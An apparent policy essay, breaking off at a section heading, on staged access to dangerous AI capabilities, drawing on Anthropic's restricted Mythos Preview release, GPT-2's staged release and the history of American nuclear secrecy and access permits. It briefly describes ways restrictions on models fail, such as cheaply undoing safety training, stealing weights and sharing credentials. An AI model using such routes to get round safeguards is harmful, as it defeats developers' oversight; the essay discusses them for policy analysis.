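# Staged access to dangerous AI capabilities and the lessons of nuclear research secrecy

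## What does it mean to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge?

Staged access means giving a capability first to a few vetted users and then to more in steps, with the option of stopping at any step. In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic did this with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, which could use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, attributes the decision to the fact that the same skills can be used to repair software or to attack it. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the scheme, says the purpose was to give defenders a head start.

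The hope behind staged access resembles that behind nuclear secrecy, which the United States imposed on its bomb research during the Second World War and kept up afterwards. An opponent who has to work everything out alone needs longer, and whoever holds the secret can use the intervening years. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends a good deal on what spreads, so some terms need defining first.

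A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers add *safeguards*, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. A capability is *dual-use* if it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, through sharing, copying, theft or independent work. *Rediscovery* happens when someone else independently finds what the first discoverer has kept secret.

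### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the paper's categories apply to nuclear weapons. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, because its details are what make it dangerous. The idea that fission could make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared developer may need only the idea to work out the rest. A successful test gives similar help by proving that a bomb is possible. Pointing out an especially potent possibility creates an attention hazard if an adversary might otherwise have overlooked it, even if it is already in the open literature. Concealment can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

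Restricting Mythos Preview kept the model out of most hands. It did not address the idea hazard, because Anthropic announced at the same time that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and every rival developer could conclude that a similar model was within reach. But saying nothing would have left software makers outside the programme without warning.

Bostrom also suggests that leaks may increase as the gap between leader and follower widens, and that secrecy may not be able to protect a lead of more than about one generation of weapons. If so, a leader who invents faster gains no extra lead and only hurries both sides towards more destructive weapons. He offers no data for this conjecture, which is about military research, but it is a reason not to assume that the delay stays the same however fast the leader works.

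### Facts, tools and materials

Facts and methods, such as the physics of fission, can spread, and so can tools that apply a method for their user, such as AI models. To act on any of these, an attacker also needs materials and skill. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without *fissile material*, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, however much physics they know. Much laboratory work also depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice or from skilled colleagues and that written instructions do not convey.

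Someone who could never find a flaw in a web browser alone can ask a capable model to find one, and can use the answer without fully understanding it. This gain is called *uplift*, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than with the other means they have. In an attack on software, the model may supply most of what the attacker lacks, because little else is needed besides a computer, while a biological or nuclear weapon still requires materials and practical skill.

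The owner of a tool can also let others use it without handing it over, which is not possible with a fact. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work when it runs on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore keep the file on its own servers and let users send requests to the model over the internet. Shevlane compares this to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He calls it *structured access*, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to get round the use controls.

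Shevlane favors hosting largely because the alternative, publishing some information and holding back the rest, is weak. Partial disclosure works for plain facts, as when a government reveals how many warheads it has but keeps other details secret. With how-to knowledge, he argues, there is no point at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code that produces text, so users could generate nothing unless they found a substitute online, which gave them the full capability. Information is also hard to govern once it is shared, because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can pass it on.

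Published weights have all these drawbacks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, comes with "no undo button". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that after releasing a hosted model, its developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off users, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. None of this is possible for a downloaded copy. The copy's built-in safeguards may not last either. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training for less than 200 dollars of computing, so even if the original tests well, the versions others make from it may not be safe. Licences are weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models had served Chinese military purposes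 despite an explicit ban in the licence.

Hosting a model restricts access less effectively in practice than in principle. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that approved users can share their credentials or screens, and that people who receive the model files can pass them on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

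### The rungs of access

Solaiman's gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud access (which lets other software call the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are public too. Greater openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for the developer to control. Four of these levels matter most for the question of delay.

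| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Only the developer's own staff | Everything, including keeping the model's existence secret | Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described but did not release |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations, for agreed purposes | Monitor, cut off users, widen or close the circle | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
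| General use with safeguards | Any customer, within limits | Monitor, cut off users, tighten safeguards, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing, for copies that people already have | R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025 |

A developer can offer the same model at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available to vetted security teams and life scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind combines such protections: it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors for attempts at misuse, can restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users,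 and guards the weights against theft. The other protections depend on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who steals them has the equivalent of an open-weight model.

Toh and Jain stress that deciding how capable a model may become is separate from deciding who may have it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes basing access to cyber capabilities on their risk. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny access to high-risk ones by default, except for selected defenders.

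### GPT-2 as an early trial

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Meanwhile, four research institutions worked with OpenAI on misuse, detection and bias. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to give OpenAI time to test for bias and prepare for misuse while society got used to such models.

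During those nine months, OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no significant steps towards it. Meanwhile, students replicated the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one, because motivated people could reproduce the result.

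GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence for delay. The feared misuse did not appear, but that is what one would expect whether the wait had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. Shevlane classes the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

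### Delay, denial and who has to wait

*Nonproliferation* tries to keep a capability from spreading at all, or for as long as possible. A policy of delay accepts that the capability will spread and tries to gain some time before it does. Anthropic's plan for Mythos was a policy of delay. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview but said its eventual goal was for users to safely deploy models of that class at scale.

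The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that denial cannot last because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls fast, even as the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Stopping terrorist misuse means restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land because soil contains traces of the metal. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective.

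She favours limited efforts to lengthen the time before dangerous capabilities spread, which she calls an *adaptation buffer* when society uses it to prepare. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation, if pressed, would turn out to want a delay of a year or two, in which case much of the dispute is about wording. She disagrees in substance with those who think indefinite denial is both feasible and worth the surveillance it would require.

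The obvious measure of a delay is the *lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in one that anyone can obtain. But the delay differs from one actor to another, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) centres its analysis on that difference. A state agency, an organised criminal group or a well-funded competitor may be able to steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. A terrorist group without money or specialists may have to wait for an open release, but so may the IT department of a small hospital. Restriction can therefore backfire by delaying defenders longer than it delays the sophisticated attackers the developer had in mind. Release is not necessarily better, because it narrows the gap between strong and weak actors but also raises the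 total capability in circulation. The paper recommends comparing the effects actor by actor.

OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in 2019, when it sorted the possible abusers of GPT-2 by skill and resources. It could follow amateurs and moderately skilled programmers on public forums, but it could hardly observe state-sponsored groups, which it thought were the most likely to have both the means and the motive.

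### The argument for delay

Set out as premises, the case for staged access runs like this:

1. The capability is dangerous: in the wrong hands it would add substantially to the harm that people can do.
2. Few hold it at first.
3. Those few can limit access to it.
4. Others will take time to get it, whether by theft, imitation or rediscovery.
5. Defenders can use that time to reduce the harm the capability will do once it spreads.
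6. The gain is worth the cost, including the cost to legitimate users who have to wait.

If all six premises hold, whoever has the capability should restrict it first and widen access later. The following sections test them against nuclear history and experience with AI models so far.

Premise 4 could be false for states but true for terrorist groups, in which case a narrower version of the argument would still hold. If premise 5 is false, a delay still protects the people whom attacks would have hurt during the delay, but the danger is just as great when it ends, and premise 6 becomes much harder to defend.

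One of the drawbacks in premise 6 is political. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access centralises power in the hands of AI developers, who also have a commercial interest in selling their services. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that distributing copies of the technology does not distribute power over it, because each recipient can use it but has no say over how others do, and people who already have money, data and legal authority may well gain most. This is a fair answer to the claim that openness equalises power by itself, but it offers little to a software company that lacks access when a vetted competitor has it. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have historically often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say that their dealings need protection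 from public scrutiny.

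## How was nuclear research kept secret?

Physicists made the first attempts to keep nuclear research secret. When they asked the American government for help, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Over the next twenty years the task passed to a committee of scientists, then to the Army, then to a civilian agency backed by statute, and each change altered who had access to the research.

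| Arrangement | Who had access | Who did not | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed pact, 1939 | Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark | Laboratories in the dictatorships, and the public | Nobody; authors and journal editors would have complied voluntarily |
| Review of papers, from 1940 | A limited number of researchers | Other readers of scientific journals | A committee of American physicists, through the editors |
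| Wartime compartments | Cleared staff, each for their own task | Everyone else, including colleagues on other tasks | Civilian research administrators, then the Army |
| Restricted Data, from 1946 | People with government clearance | Everyone else | The Atomic Energy Commission, under a statute |
| Access permits, from 1955 | Approved American companies and individuals, for civilian data only | The public and most foreigners | The Atomic Energy Commission |

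### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled to England in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one, and he feared its consequences from the start. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that results in the dangerous area should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists had little enthusiasm for his efforts. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable (correctly, for the mechanisms he then had in mind), suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found secrecy alien to science.

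In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium with neutrons. If this splitting, called fission, released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep any such result secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

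On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that a cable might follow with a proposal to withhold publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Columbia's physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the delay after Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each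 fission releases, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

The full proposal went to Paris in a cable at the end of March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt established who had made the discovery, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in four countries. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he cooperated and drafted a letter asking his own institute to wait.

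Joliot refused for several reasons, according to Weart, who had the cables and later interviews with participants. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team needed to publish first to attract money for industrial nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. And an American news service had wrongly described their discovery as confirmation of earlier work at the Carnegie Institution, so the Americans already seemed to be disclosing their work. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent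 before all the Americans had joined the pact, but Weart's explanation is better documented.

George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish. By Szilard's account, he did so partly because of a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they were no longer secret, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

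On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe what followed in *Nuclear Fission*. On 24 April two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. By 29 April Germany's education ministry had convened a conference, which decided to secure all the uranium in the country. In Britain, a minister asked on 26 April for whatever Belgian uranium the government could get. Soviet physicists also noticed the French paper, though Weart is less sure that it started their programme.

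A successful pact would probably have delayed these programmes, but it is hard to say by how much. The discovery of fission was already public, and newspapers were speculating about bombs. German scientists were also still publishing their work. In June, the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review of the worldwide research, with a calculation that pointed to a violent explosion.

### A committee that worked

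When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while American and Soviet journals continued to publish on it. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act. He suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they had no established reputation to rely on. At a meeting in April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, a Navy observer, replied that the scientists could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

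Physicists kept nuclear research secret one paper at a time. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work, though he also used it to put pressure on the government. Albert Einstein wrote on his behalf that the paper would appear in due course if officials were not interested, and the uranium committee met and asked Szilard to defer it. The next result at issue was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, now took Szilard's side. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.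 Szilard persuaded him to delay it, partly by implying that an official scheme for withholding papers was under way.

There was no such scheme, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not connected their work with fission. British scientists were annoyed enough to protest through their embassy, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules. The episode showed a weakness in letting authors decide whether to publish, since they may not recognise that a result is dangerous.

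By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun to organise a system for reviewing fission papers before publication. Through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, he asked journal editors to send potentially sensitive papers to a subcommittee that he chaired. Its members, who included Pegram and Szilard's ally Eugene Wigner, reviewed the papers by post and released the harmless ones. The rest were withheld from publication and sent to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest. Weart writes that American fission research was under total censorship within weeks, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

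Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed fewer people to agree. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the decisive neutron experiment. With so few laboratories involved, one refusal was enough to end the pact. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France and British scientists were already silent, so Breit needed only the Americans, and a few editors controlled nearly everything they published.

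The enemy was also closer. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Both schemes protected scientists' credit by recording dates, but that did little for anyone who, like the French, expected rivals to publish anyway. Weart suggests that the French might have found the 1939 plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

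Scientists who withheld papers mostly received the credit they had been promised, though slowly. The Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues, who discovered plutonium, sent letters about it to the *Physical Review* during the war. When one was published in 1946, it carried a note saying that they had voluntarily withheld it and that parts had been cut to meet declassification rules.

### Compartments, and a silence that gave something away

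The government took charge in stages. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, a group of mostly civilian scientists and administrators under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and it took over the uranium work. To convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret, its leaders took an oath of allegiance, made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, and adopted *compartmentalisation*, the rule that people receive only the classified information they need for their own task. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* argues that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's Manhattan Project to build the bomb, inherited this rule and enforced it more strictly, though scientists later blamed it on him.

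The Army took over in 1942 and extended the controls to employees of private companies and universities. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, badge colours marked what each person could know. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes the system. Yellow badges let guards into technical areas but didn't entitle them to any classified information. Blue badges allowed clerks to see schedules and names, and red ones gave technicians and secretaries access to what their own jobs required. Scientists with white badges could learn technical secrets as their work demanded, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where all of them could talk across compartments.

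Elsewhere, compartmentalisation did some damage. The secretary of Bush's committee later said the committee had probably taken it too far, because separate programmes sometimes needed the same component and could have saved time by talking. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the British report on whether a bomb was feasible, and Breit was secretive about the research he coordinated. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* judges that the two men together probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

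The gap in publications also drew attention to the secret research. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, was serving as an army officer in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research. This is the danger Bostrom describes, that concealment can show an adversary where to look. Breit's committee was only partly responsible for the missing articles. Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so few papers reached the committee, and the journals would have thinned out even without censorship.

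The effect of Flerov's letter is uncertain. According to the Wilson Center's note to its document collection *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports together prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Spies were reporting directly on the Anglo-American project, in more detail than anyone could infer from missing journal articles.

### The Smyth Report and the case for openness

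Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves had commissioned it because the project would have to justify its vast spending. Smyth wrote at length about the industrial effort of producing plutonium but deliberately left out implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. Critics still claimed that he had given away the secret. Bernstein thinks Smyth mainly revealed how hard it is to make the materials. If so, partial disclosure carried less risk here than in Shevlane's examples of how-to knowledge, because a reader who understood the whole account would still have needed to obtain plutonium.

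Many scientists wanted more openness. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they argued in 1945 that any time gained through secrecy would come with a large loss in the country's scientific productivity, because research depends on open communication. Sharing work also lets others find mistakes. In 1939, for example, Szilard and Fermi believed they had shown that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek visited and pointed out their error. An isolated group might have taken much longer to find it.

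Another argument was that there was little to protect. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow had written on the eve of the war that the bomb was no secret, since every large laboratory would reach the same results. He was right about the general physics but less right about particular measurements, as the German error over carbon showed. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and were not bound by the Manhattan Project's clearances or secrecy pledges, began seminars to work out the technical details of the bomb for themselves.

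Secrecy can also keep a country from seeing how far behind it is. The United States classified its research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce power by joining light atoms. When it released the work in 1958 and compared notes with Soviet scientists, Bernstein recalls, the Russians had more to teach than to learn. Weart adds that even Szilard and Teller later argued strongly for open publication. This means that secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts and the more people it covers. It doesn't show that Szilard and Teller were wrong to seek secrecy in 1940, when the danger was immediate and few papers were involved.

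### Secret by default

Congress kept the controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created *Restricted Data*, a legal category of nuclear information that is secret unless the government releases it. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that this act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

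The definition depends on subject matter, so it can apply to the ideas of people who never worked for the government. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working with a private company, applied for patents on using lasers to produce fusion and learned that the government considered his ideas classified. Weapons scientists had already had the same ideas in secret, but Brueckner could not have known this and could argue that he had them first. The Commission also policed what former insiders wrote. In 1950 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, published an article about the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew Bethe, thinks the article was careful not to reveal secrets, but the Commission thought that an article by someone of Bethe's standing was itself revealing, and had several thousand copies destroyed.

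Total secrecy suited a weapons programme but made a civilian industry almost impossible, because a company could not design a power reactor without reactor data. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, which led to the Atoms for Peace programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. It also allowed agreements with friendly nations, including the exchange of some classified civilian information once both sides had agreed on security. By mid-1957, 36 such agreements were in force.

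### The access permits

The Atomic Energy Commission introduced access permits, which allowed American companies to obtain classified information about civilian nuclear energy. These permits are the part of this history that most resembles staged access. The Commission's *Twentieth Semiannual Report* (1956) reported 912 permits, and its *Twenty-second Semiannual Report* (1957) reported 1,327.

A company needed a permit, and each employee who would see the information also needed personal clearance. An "L" clearance covered data classified as Confidential. A "Q" clearance, which was harder to get, also covered Secret data, but only in specific categories. By June 1957 some 20,000 clearances were active under the programme, about fifteen for every permit. Permit holders had bought more than 22,000 Confidential reports and 5,600 Secret ones. They could also use six classified libraries and attend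 technical meetings. Permits lasted two years, and the Commission renewed 76 of the first 85 that came up for renewal, at the holders' request.

Permits went to many kinds of businesses, including 153 utilities, 158 makers of metal products and 79 insurance companies, which had to price the risk of reactor accidents. Lawyers, publishers and one tobacco firm also received them. In early 1957 the Commission for the first time issued more permits for Secret data than for Confidential data, which it attributed to companies moving from general curiosity to particular projects.

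The rules survive. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), differs in detail from that of the 1950s but shows how such a scheme sorts its applicants:

- For most Confidential data, an applicant must show only a potential use in its business.
- For Secret data, it must show a need, category by category, and describe the project in which it would use the information.
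- For the most sensitive civilian subjects, such as plutonium production, it must be directly engaged in substantial work that requires the data, or supply professional services to a permit holder that is.
- Weapons design and anything classified Top Secret are not available on any permit.

Foreign companies, individuals who are not American citizens, and organisations controlled from certain listed countries cannot apply for a permit. Officials may ask for more information at any time and then change or revoke the permit. Holders pay for the services they use and give up certain claims to compensation if the government makes their inventions secret. Those working on uranium enrichment must also license the resulting inventions to the government at reasonable royalties and report their technical progress every quarter.

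Meanwhile the Commission kept widening access to information. In a review that began in February 1957, it examined some 18,700 classified documents. It made about 9,100 public and lowered another 5,300 from Secret to Confidential, where many more permit holders could read them. Whole subjects could also be opened in stages. Controlled fusion was still classified when the Commission held a meeting on it for permit holders in Berkeley in February 1957, but by September 1958 scientists were presenting the research openly in Geneva. The Commission widened access for foreigners case by case. In January 1957, for example, it authorised an American company to share Restricted Data with Belgian engineers whom the company was training to develop a reactor.

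These figures show that industry wanted the information, and that a government could vet more than a thousand organisations and still keep weapons data out of the programme. They do not measure how well permit holders kept the secrets. Revoking a permit could stop a company from buying more reports, but its engineers would still know what they had read.

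## How much time did nuclear secrecy buy?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Secrecy was not responsible for all of that time. Withholding knowledge does not delay a country that would have lacked the uranium, the money or the wish to make a bomb anyway. To measure what secrecy achieved, one would need to know when each country would have had a bomb if the research had been open, which nobody can observe. But historians can often tell what was holding a programme up, and in many cases it was something other than missing information.

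### Germany and the graphite

The carbon measurement that Fermi reluctantly withheld in 1940 is the usual example of a secret that mattered. Weart writes that publishing it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists' own measurement led them to give up on carbon and turn to heavy water, which they never got enough of. French, British and at first Soviet scientists also neglected carbon, so the American figure could have redirected all of them.

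Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that the measurement was decisive. They examined the German wartime reports and found that Walther Bothe, the physicist whose mistake supposedly misled Germany, was right about the graphite he had, which was less pure than any that Fermi's group considered. Bothe did blame the carbon itself for absorption caused by impurities, but Wilhelm Hanle, a colleague in Göttingen, identified the main impurity within months, and the German Army acknowledged it in its review of February 1942.

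The Army gave up on graphite anyway. Its reviewers thought purer graphite was practically impossible to produce, and the steel industry was desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite. After the winter of 1941, the Army also wanted only projects that would produce results soon. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but they succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania and claiming the highest priority in war production.

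If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, as their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had already predicted, but they would still have had to obtain some. Publishing the figure in the spring of 1940, when Germany was winning, might still have set off a more determined search for it. But the American raw material that German manufacturers had relied on for their best graphite had stopped arriving that January.

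Knowing how much enriched uranium a bomb needs may have mattered more. In early 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that the amount was far smaller than people had supposed. Their memorandum led to a British report that reached Washington and, through a spy, Moscow, but not Berlin. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that the lack of any German equivalent was the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, because nobody could give the authorities a reason to commit large sums.

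Even so, I would hesitate

 to credit secrecy with this. Frisch and Peierls did the work in a few days and on their own initiative, and they had trained under many of the same teachers as the German physicists, who apparently never tried. The Germans also rediscovered the idea in Louis Turner's withheld paper, that a reactor could make a new explosive element. The Army's 1942 review praised the prospect, but Popp and colleagues found that nobody had begun work on it.

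They conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. It could not have built a uranium bomb, and could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940. The whole wartime nuclear effort cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about the scientists, who he thinks worked as hard as they could with what they had, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort.

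OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official American history, counts it as a success that the project stayed secret from Germany and Japan. That may be so, but Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence of what it knew. Officials may have had reports and disbelieved them, or failed to pass them on. Katja Grace studied Szilard's secrecy efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded, according to MIRI's *New report*, that they probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy was a sensible precaution, although the German bomb programme he feared turned out not to exist.

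### Who tested, and when

| Country | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
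| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | 1998 (claimed, disputed) | – |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | None | – |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | 2017 (claimed) | – |

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. The Soviet date is for the first test comparable to the American one. An earlier, more limited Soviet design produced some fusion in August 1953.

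The longer gaps in the table mostly reflect when governments decided to build a bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 and China in January 1955, while French governments committed themselves only gradually during the 1950s. After deciding, the Soviet Union took four years, Britain nearly six and China nearly ten. More information was public by the time of the later programmes, so they should have been faster if information had been the main constraint. China had a much smaller industrial base than the Soviet Union and lost its Soviet technical help partway through.

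Britain is the clearest case of American secrecy withholding something useful. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and Britain had to build its own plants and redo work that the United States had already finished. This must have delayed the British programme somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much, because post-war Britain was also short of money and materials.

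### What American officials expected

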